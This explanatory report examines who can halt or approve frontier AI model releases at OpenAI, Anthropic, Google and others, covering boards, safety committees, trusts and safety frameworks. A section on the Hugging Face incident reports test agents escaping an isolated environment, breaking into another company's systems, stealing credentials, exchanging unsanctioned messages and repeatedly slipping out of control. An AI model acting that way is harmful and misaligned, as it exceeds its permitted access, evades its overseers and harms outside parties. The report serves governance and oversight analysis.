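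Still, the directors had the authority to do much more. After ChatGPT, they could have passed a resolution requiring notice of every major launch, a safety assessment sent directly to them by the staff who wrote it, and a board vote on the riskiest models. OpenAI has since given a committee the power to halt releases, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the same trial about delayed models. A similar rule in 2022 would have let the directors stop a launch without dismissing anyone. If Altman had then broken it, they could have told the staff exactly what he had done, which would have been easier to defend than saying he had not been consistently candid.

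## OpenAI since 2025: a safety committee that can halt a release

In 2022, no rule required OpenAI's management to bring a launch to the directors. Under October 2025 agreements with two state attorneys general, a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. In return, the attorneys general agreed not to oppose a reorganization of OpenAI's business.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

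In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with assets in California, so both states reviewed the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after the two attorneys general pressed it to. The California Attorney General (2025) set out the terms in an October 27 memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit. Delaware announced nearly the same commitments the next day.

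The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, that gives it the sole right to appoint directors and a right to remove them. Other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocates and former OpenAI staff that had opposed the original plan. If shareholders removed a director they thought too cautious, the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

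The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or issue most kinds of new shares that can vote for directors. This requirement does not cover model launches, which the agreements deal with through the safety committee and a rule about what directors may consider.

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance several interests. On safety and security, however, OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission of benefiting humanity, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code clearly allows this limit on the board because it is in the charter.

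Directors can still reach different decisions under the rule. A director could honestly believe that releasing a model that is good at finding security flaws early benefits humanity, because defenders need it. A director could also argue that OpenAI needs revenue to pursue its mission. That argument comes close to letting directors consider shareholders' interests again, and a court would struggle to tell whether a director who made it was thinking of the mission or the share price. The rule works best against an explicit trade-off, such as a decision recorded in a board paper to accept a known danger to meet a sales target.

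The attorneys general could in principle sue if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, whereas at an ordinary public benefit corporation only shareholders could bring such a claim. But neither attorney general has a right to approve releases.

### A power to halt, or a right to approve?

OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, before the agreements. At first, Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left it later that year. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee had four members when O'Brien (2025) interviewed him for *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers that the committee already had.

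The memorandum keeps the committee inside the nonprofit and confirms that the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release, so management can follow the safety framework and still have a release halted.

The memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A power to halt would instead let management launch without approval until the committee objected. The memorandum includes both powers, and the word "effective" leaves some doubt about whether the committee's silence counts as consent. By September 2026 OpenAI had not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers.

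If the company broke the contract, the Foundation would have to sue, but nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. California's involvement makes the arrangement stronger. OpenAI must send the attorney general any material amendment to the contract and give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. It cannot end the memorandum without California's written consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The Foundation's board could still try to narrow the committee's role after giving notice. But OpenAI has promised that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so abolishing that power would break the agreement.

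Kolter cannot halt a release alone, since committees normally act by majority vote. But as chair, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they are given about safety and security. This access to information depends on what management gives the directors.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached the public

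OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main safety framework, sets out the steps below the committee. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so its path to release is the hardest test of the system so far.

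Staff first run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. The company expanded its tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

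Staff then write a second report on how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent this and how much risk would remain. After reading the report, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate.

The group has a right to be consulted, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The group cannot delay a launch by withholding its advice, because the framework lets leadership decide without it and states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

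The Safety and Security Committee comes last in the framework's process. It can see how the process works, demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework does not require management to wait for the committee. It dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, so it does not mention the approval right or the committee's own power to halt a release.

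OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on September 3, with much stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. The committee's role in this is unclear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described in detail in August how the company was preparing for models like Astra, but did not mention the committee.

Later that month OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns that the company's researchers raised. Management can postpone a model on its own authority, so the delay doesn't show that the committee used its veto.

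### Two frameworks, one of them legally binding

Astra also exposed a gap in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of Critical models until it had specified adequate safeguards. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it did not. Not For Private Gain (2026) objects that OpenAI improvised its safeguards for Astra rather than setting them in advance in a written standard.

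OpenAI did specify safeguards in its August account, including stronger isolation of test environments and closer monitoring. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework. The safeguards may have been good, but a company that sets the standard after building the model can adjust the standard to fit it, and the framework existed partly to prevent this.

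In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. This is the framework that SB 53 obliges the company to follow. The coalition Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the older Preparedness Framework. The new framework applies mainly to publicly released models. Under it, OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the Preparedness Framework commits the company to working with outside testers in some circumstances. The coalition also found no equivalent of the older framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level.

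When OpenAI (2026) published the new document, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. In practice, OpenAI's stricter promises are mostly voluntary, while its legally binding ones are narrower. If management broke only the Preparedness Framework, California would find it harder to seek a penalty for breach of a framework, although it could still argue that OpenAI had misled the public about its safety practices.

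The committee's power to halt a release does not depend on either framework, so that power is more valuable when management rewrites one of them shortly before a launch.

### The committee's record

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he had to answer under oath as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*. He testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. On many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. Kolter said the company had not resisted.

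Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee does something, because he was under oath and other witnesses and documents could have contradicted him. The reference to a "final review" also suggests that the committee normally examines models before their release, whether or not the framework requires it.

The committee's past delays are much weaker evidence that it could win a serious dispute. The public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why, and some of the delays may predate the restructuring. If management accepted a delay without argument, the delay may have done little harm to the business. As in the Moelis case, the lack of open conflict may mean only that one side never proposed anything the other would refuse. A better test would be whether the committee could stop the release of a profitable model that the chief executive wanted to launch.

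The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. A committee that can refuse to finish its review until it sees certain test results can influence which tests the company runs without accusing anyone of recklessness. This only works if management accepts that it must wait.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI did not realize its agents were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

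Employees had seen signs of trouble for weeks, according to a timeline that Not For Private Gain assembled from OpenAI's own accounts and press reports. In May a team noticed that agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to a set of tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. A system that monitors the models' written reasoning was not running on those tests.

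Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any of these warnings reached the committee. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the later investigation. The directors probably heard nothing because the employees closest to the problem did not recognize how serious it was. That would resemble the communication gap between Boeing's engineers and its board before the first 737 MAX crash. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, it would have to explain why it thought that was safe.

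After the incident, OpenAI acted faster than Boeing's board had after the first crash. It immediately paused work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then restarted each kind of work under tighter controls. In August it published a technical report, and the outside groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of what the agents had done. As far as the public record shows, management took most of these actions, so they reveal little about the committee. But the incident put the directors on notice, and anyone bringing an oversight claim over a similar breach in 2027 would begin with what the committee learned from this one.

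California's attorney general has since sued the Foundation and the company under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company resisted subpoenas. No court has ruled on these allegations.

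The introduction to the complaint refers to the Foundation and the company jointly as "OpenAI" and blames the organization's culture and monitoring, not particular directors. The suit nevertheless shows that the 2025 agreement gives OpenAI only limited protection. California promised not to object to the restructuring but expressly kept its rights in any other litigation.

### Overlapping boards and missing staff

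Critics mostly accept that the committee has substantial formal powers, but they doubt that its members are independent or well informed enough to use them.

When Not For Private Gain reviewed the first ten months, Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. The other directors had to supervise the company on behalf of a charity while also helping to run it. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, lead companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The Foundation itself has a financial interest in growth because it received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion and will get more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that this interest could bias the committee towards speed. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker,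 2026), thinks the agreements protect the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but said of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

OpenAI had promised both states that, within a year, a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the federal government on testing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining both boards, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is a non-voting observer at the company. He also joined the safety committee.

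The California memorandum refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean that someone already on both boards in October 2025 had to give up the company seat. Delaware's version requires only that two directors not be on the company's board, and even *OpenAI Report Card*, a very critical review of the first year, accepts that the appointment met the requirement. The appointment still left nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards. The change is bigger on the committee, where two of the five members now owe no duties to the company's shareholders if the three who served alongside Kolter in 2025 have stayed.

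The committee's resources are a more practical problem, because its members are part-time directors and the company employs thousands of people. In 2025 the coalition asked for full-time staff and outside experts to support them. A year later it found no public sign of any, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. During *Musk v. Altman*, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the Foundation employed safety researchers. He testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". His answer fits the Foundation's hiring, but because the question was about researchers, it may not describe how he sees the committee.

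Under the memorandum, the company must provide, free of charge, the staff and services that the Foundation reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee has no staff, the Foundation cannot easily blame the company, because the Foundation's board has probably not insisted on having any.

The committee also depends on the quality of the safety assessments it receives. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that the Financial Times said OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In November the company brought in four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to work inside it (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They could give the committee a second opinion on management's safety reports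 if their findings reach it directly and before a launch.

Outsiders cannot settle most of these questions because OpenAI has published so little. The company must issue a public report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The coalition Not For Private Gain had found no such report by September 2026, a month before the first anniversary, though the memorandum sets no precise date. The coalition wants the report to cover when the committee has intervened, what staff it has and what it knew before the Hugging Face incident.

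### Does the power cover training and internal use?

The Hugging Face agents were running on models that OpenAI had not released, so a power limited to releases could not have stopped them. Whether the committee's authority extends beyond releases depends partly on what "safety and security" means, and OpenAI has not publicly defined the term. Kolter told O'Brien that it covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including harm to users' mental health. That shows which dangers Kolter thinks the committee should consider, but not at which stages of a model's development and use the committee has authority.

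| Document | Training | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum with California (2025) | Committee oversees safety practices in "model development" | Not mentioned separately | Committee can halt it |
| Preparedness Framework (2025) | Safeguards required for Critical models | Covers major new AI agents, even if only staff use them | Covers every frontier model |
| Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Risk assessment may take place during development | Covered in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight | Covered |

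The memorandum doesn't say outright whether the committee can order a training run to stop, but the better reading seems to be that it can. The committee's approval right applies to company actions relating to safety and security practices in both development and deployment. Starting a training run on a model that might attack other computers is plainly such an action, and the word "development" would add very little if the right didn't cover it. On a narrower reading, the committee can ask for safer training but cannot stop a run, because halting a release is the strongest measure the memorandum names and the phrase "up to and including" could make that the limit of the committee's power. The unpublished contract could decide the matter either way.

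Even under the narrow reading, the Foundation has other ways to intervene. The Preparedness Framework lets the board reverse management's decisions, including those about models still in development. The Foundation can also replace the company's directors, though that has some of the same drawbacks as dismissing a chief executive.

A committee of part-time directors would also be too slow to respond to urgent security alerts. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August 2026, software alerts the safety, security and research teams when an agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. For training and internal use, the committee's more realistic job is to approve such rules in advance and check that staff obey them when a pause would delay an important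 model.

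## Anthropic: a trust that elects the board majority

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Its main outside check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, affects products less directly than OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a particular model. The trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, who have a board's usual authority over management, and its trustees own no stock in the company. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an offering at $83 a share. The offering also gave the seven co-founders a special share of their own, so the trust now shares control with them.

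### Five classes of stock

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the shareholders' interests against the public's. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus as of November 2, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
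| F (one share) | A limited liability company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board, but has no general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

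The founders' Class F share keeps 50.1% of the general votes however much new stock the company issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so the seven founders together hold about a tenth of the company. If they all keep their pledges, they will own about 2% of the company but still cast more than half of the general votes.

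Other investors can win a general vote only if the founders support them or disagree among themselves. If no majority of founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the public's Class A votes. A shareholder proposal on model safety would therefore fail if most founders agreed to oppose it. The Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

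### The arithmetic of seven seats

The board has seven seats, and the trust elects four. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists who held the seats on October 7, before the offering. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who leads the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned in May. Common shareholders had elected the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board. Holders of preferred stock had elected the investor Yasmin Razavi. Since the offering, the founders' share has controlled the election of the other three directors.

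If all seven directors attend, four votes pass a resolution. The trust's directors can therefore overrule management without the other three directors' votes, but only if all four agree. If one of their seats is empty and the other three directors oppose them, they can get a three-to-three tie at best. Under Delaware's default rule a tied motion fails, so a launch would go ahead if the board tied on a motion to stop it.

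Before the offering, Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So while Kreps's seat was empty, Dario Amodei and two other directors could have passed a motion even if all three of the trust's directors voted against it.

It is unclear whether this tie-breaking vote survived. loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before the offering closed. Neither the governance summary on the cover of the November prospectus nor Lichtenberg's account of the new share classes mentions a tie-break. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic dropped it, because a short summary could easily leave out a rule about tied votes. The trust can avoid the problem by keeping its four seats filled.

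One of those seats may be harder to fill than the others because the proposed charter attaches additional approval requirements to it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). How much this weakens the trust depends on who must approve the director and what happens if they refuse. If they could refuse every candidate, the trust would be guaranteed only three votes.

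The prospectus wording allows for both difficulties. Under it, the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove its directors, and those directors will make up a majority of the board's "authorized members". That guarantees the trust a majority of the seats, but not of the directors in office on a given day.

### From risk assessment to release

Anthropic's main safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Until February 2026, the company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It then rewrote the policy to separate what it would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said it could not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. It reasoned that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

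Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main document for decisions about catastrophic risk is a Risk Report. That version took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Staff experts assess what the company's models can do, how someone could misuse them, whether the models themselves might cause serious harm, and how well the safeguards work. The report must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Other employees then look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments.

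The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of implementing the policy. They make "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and decide on "any downstream deployment or development plans". They then promptly share the decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the trust. So neither the directors nor the trustees normally have to approve the decision.

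The officer might have a veto. The policy gives the decision to both the chief executive and the officer, and it lists approving deployments among the officer's duties, which suggests that either can refuse. But it sets out no procedure for a disagreement, and it does not stop the chief executive from replacing an officer who refuses. An officer who disagreed with the chief executive could take the matter to the board, whose authority over the release does not come from the policy.

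The policy requires "explicit approval of the Risk Report by the Board and LTBT" (the trust) when what it calls marginal risk analysis "plays a major role in a decision to move forward". This is the argument that Anthropic's own systems add relatively little danger, given the dangers that other developers' systems pose anyway. Suppose a new model could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. If Anthropic concludes that its safeguards will prevent this, the two executives can approve the plan themselves. If it concludes that the safeguards might fail, but that criminals could get the same help from a competitor's model, the executives also need approval from the board and the trust.

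This clause is the closest thing the trust has to a veto. The trustees can refuse even if every director and executive wants to proceed. But management writes the report, so it makes the initial judgment on whether the argument about competitors plays a major role. As a partial safeguard against abuse, the policy requires the report to analyse competitors' models and safeguards if Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead even partly by comparison with others. Trustees who received a long analysis of this kind without a request for their approval would have good reason to object.

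The approval clause also leaves a gap in timing, because it mentions only the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with every model. When Anthropic publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the clause doesn't mention this analysis. Management could argue that it may launch between reports and seek approval with the next one. The policy would be clearer if it said that approval must come before launch, but that is already the better reading, because the clause applies to a decision to "move forward" and approval three months after a launch would be pointless.

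The trust also has some influence over the evidence. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its consent to the choice of reviewers. The company must also brief the trustees regularly on training, test results and safeguards. But an outside review would not necessarily delay a launch. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes reviews will finish before the board and trust consider the report, but does not yet require this.

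The policy's firmest promises to delay depend on Anthropic's competitors. One applies if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. According to the policy, the company will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold and will have to use its judgment.

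The board's safety and risk committee has a less definite role. According to Sharma, the prospectus says the committee helps oversee the safety and security of models. The same filing describes a Frontier Red Team that studies, before each release, whether a model could help cyberattackers. The team's findings may lead the company to delay a release, restrict access or keep the model from general use. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the committee no separate task. Unlike OpenAI's committee, it has no published power to halt a release, although the full board could delegate that power to it.

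### If management ignored the trust

The trust's approval right comes from a company policy, which is a weaker basis for a veto than any of the legal forms that emerged from the *Moelis* litigation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, which take effect once "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT". The directors must therefore consult the trustees, but could remove the approval right over their objections. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, though one of them gave the trust its powers over outside reviews. The trustees' best protection is to elect directors who would vote against removing the approval right.

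Breaking the policy would not necessarily break the law either. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and handles statutes such as California's SB 53 through separate compliance frameworks. A launch that broke only the policy might not breach the framework that SB 53 makes binding, as with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Employees would be most likely to notice. At least 200 of them receive the complete Risk Report, and staff can report violations anonymously. If the company confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, but the policy does not require it to tell the trust. The policy also provides for an outside review of procedural compliance about once a year, which could expose a missing approval but would probably come too late to affect the launch.

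### What the trustees could do about a launch

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in ten days, and the trustees learn at a briefing that its safeguards failed an important test. The two executives think a late repair fixed the problem. Their case for releasing the model does not depend on what competitors have released, so they do not need the trust's approval.

The trustees could ask the directors to meet and forbid the launch, but the trust cannot give orders even to the directors it elected. Those directors owe their duties to the company, not to the trust, and would have to decide for themselves. A director who had read the evidence might honestly side with management.

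If the directors refused, the trust could replace them. Delaware law lets shareholders act by written consent unless the charter forbids it, so a holder with a single share might be able to remove a director in an afternoon. Finding a replacement would take much longer. The trustees would need qualified people willing to join a listed company's board during a dispute, one seat would need the additional approval, and the new directors would have to study the evidence before voting. By then the model in question might already have millions of users, though the new directors could probably influence the next one.

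The pre-offering charter required the company to notify the trust before certain actions. loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, and infers that the notice lets the trust use its directors to stop such transfers. An ordinary launch does not transfer the model, because customers use it on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. For launches, the trustees depend mainly on the briefings they receive under the policy.

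The trust's directors could also dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Dario Amodei would probably remain a director, since the founders' share controls the election to his seat. The founders would also still have most of the general votes. The trust's directors would have one advantage over OpenAI's old board, because independent trustees could publicly support them and fill the seat of any director who resigned under pressure.

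This power can influence decisions even when nobody uses it. A chief executive who knows that four directors might oppose a launch has a reason to address their doubts before announcing a date. The effect depends on whether the directors hear about the model early enough and whether management believes they would act.

### Who can change or override the trust

When Anthropic created the trust, Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend it. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of shareholders could also amend it without the trustees. The designers called this third route a "failsafe" that protected shareholders against the trustees, and they made the required supermajority grow over time as the company's technology became more powerful.

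Outsiders did not know how large a vote the failsafe required. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reading of an earlier charter, found a clause that required either 85% of the general voting power or separate approvals from the founders and different groups of preferred shareholders, but it was not certain that this clause was the failsafe. Later, loops found that the charter in force just before the offering did not let shareholders convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent, and concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

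The offering changed who could override the trust. Public shareholders together have at most 49.9% of the general votes, so if the founders' votes count toward an override, public shareholders could not reach any threshold above half without them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E shares carry votes on only a few matters, presumably including this one.

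If that is right, a power meant to protect investors from the trustees now belongs mostly to people inside the company. Investors angry about a delayed model could not remove the trust by themselves. But in the most likely dispute over a release, management would want to launch and the trust's directors would object. One of the two groups needed for an override would then already be on management's side.

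The employees' vote would then decide the matter. They could support management, and a formal vote would be less destructive than the resignation threats at OpenAI in 2023. They might instead side with the trust, especially if the researchers who had tested the model shared the trust's concerns. Employees who own stock would have a financial reason to prefer the launch, and those who joined because of the company's safety commitments would have a reason to oppose it.

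The founders could not ordinarily abolish the trust's share on their own. A charter amendment would need approval from the board, most of which the trust elects, and normally a separate vote by the trust as the only Class T shareholder.

### Who can enforce the trust

Outside shareholders face an unusually high threshold if they want a court to enforce the trust's terms, for example because the trustees had ignored its purpose. Sharma reports that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the voting power of the "Non-Trust Voting Shares" for a year before suing and until the case ends. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own.

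If half of the company's roughly 17 billion shares were Class A, an investor would need about 850 million of them, worth around $70 billion at the offering price. By comparison, an investor needs at most $2 million in stock to sue the directors over their balancing duty. Someone who first bought shares in the offering could not meet the one-year condition before November 2027.

The voting trustees, the company and the founders' company each have a separate right to enforce the trust, but only the trustees have the job of protecting the public benefit. If the trustees neglected it, the company and the founders' company could sue them, but might not want to if the neglect had made launches easier. Shareholders would keep their other remedies, including derivative suits against the directors. People harmed by a model have no right to enforce the trust.

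### The company's case and its critics

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* identifies a weakness in the public benefit corporation, which does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". Shareholders normally elect the board, so directors who want to stay have a reason to please them. The trust instead lets trustees who don't gain from a higher share price elect most of the board. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees hold no equity and are independent of both management and investors.

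*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The objection was strong while the trust agreement was secret and shareholders could override the trust to an unknown extent. It is weaker now that Anthropic has filed the agreement and public shareholders have lost most of their influence. The doubt now is whether the trust could do anything the founders and employees disliked. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a Harvard paper considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, though the structure had not removed the tension between mission and investors. The paper's main reservation, that a supermajority of investors could end the trust, also predates the founders' share.

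Other doubts concern the trustees. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so a majority could drop a dissenting colleague within a year. In August 2026, trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes to follow him would have a reason not to annoy management, even without owning any stock. A ban on working for the company for two or three years after leaving the trust would remove most of that temptation.

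Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four trustees in office in October were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. All have experience of difficult institutional decisions, but none is known mainly for research on AI safety. Such a background matters more for approving a Risk Report than for electing directors, because approval may depend on whether a particular test could have missed a dangerous ability. The trustees can partly compensate by ordering an outside review, as they have the right to do, if they order it early enough. With one of the five seats empty, they could also split two to two on whether to approve a report.

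Anthropic defends the founders' share as a protection for the same mission. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report, quotes the filing's description of the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to shield the founders from outside shareholders. This helps if the founders want to delay a profitable model, because investors could not vote them out. If the founders want to launch too soon, the formal check on them is the trust's four directors, provided that all four seats are filled and all four agree.

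The balance will change if enough founders leave for their share to lapse. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trust's four directors would no longer face a bloc of founders, but the other three directors would answer to Class A shareholders, who would also decide general votes, such as whether to approve a merger.

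## Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX: releases at founder-controlled companies

Anthropic's founders share control with a trust that elects most of the directors. There is no comparable body at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta or SpaceX, which has owned Elon Musk's AI developer xAI since February 2026. These three companies also publish less than OpenAI and Anthropic do about who decides whether to release a model.

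| Company | State of incorporation | Founders' share of the votes | Published description of who approves a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Delaware | Larry Page 27.4%, Sergey Brin 25.3% (April 2026) | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Meta | Delaware (as of 2025) | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% (2025) | "Senior decision-makers" take part (earlier framework) |
| SpaceX | Texas | Elon Musk, nearly 80% (before the merger with xAI) | "Risk owners" manage particular dangers (xAI, 2025) |

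### Who approves a Google model

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), published by its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, sets thresholds for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. When a model reaches a threshold, staff add safeguards and assess the risk that remains. For the higher thresholds, they also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. Google may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable.

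On paper this function has a veto, but the framework does not specify whether it is a group of executives, a panel of engineers or one person. The governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures" but names nobody. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organization GovAI objects that the framework leaves out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. These omissions matter because a reviewer who reports to the executive in charge of the launch is in a weak position to refuse.

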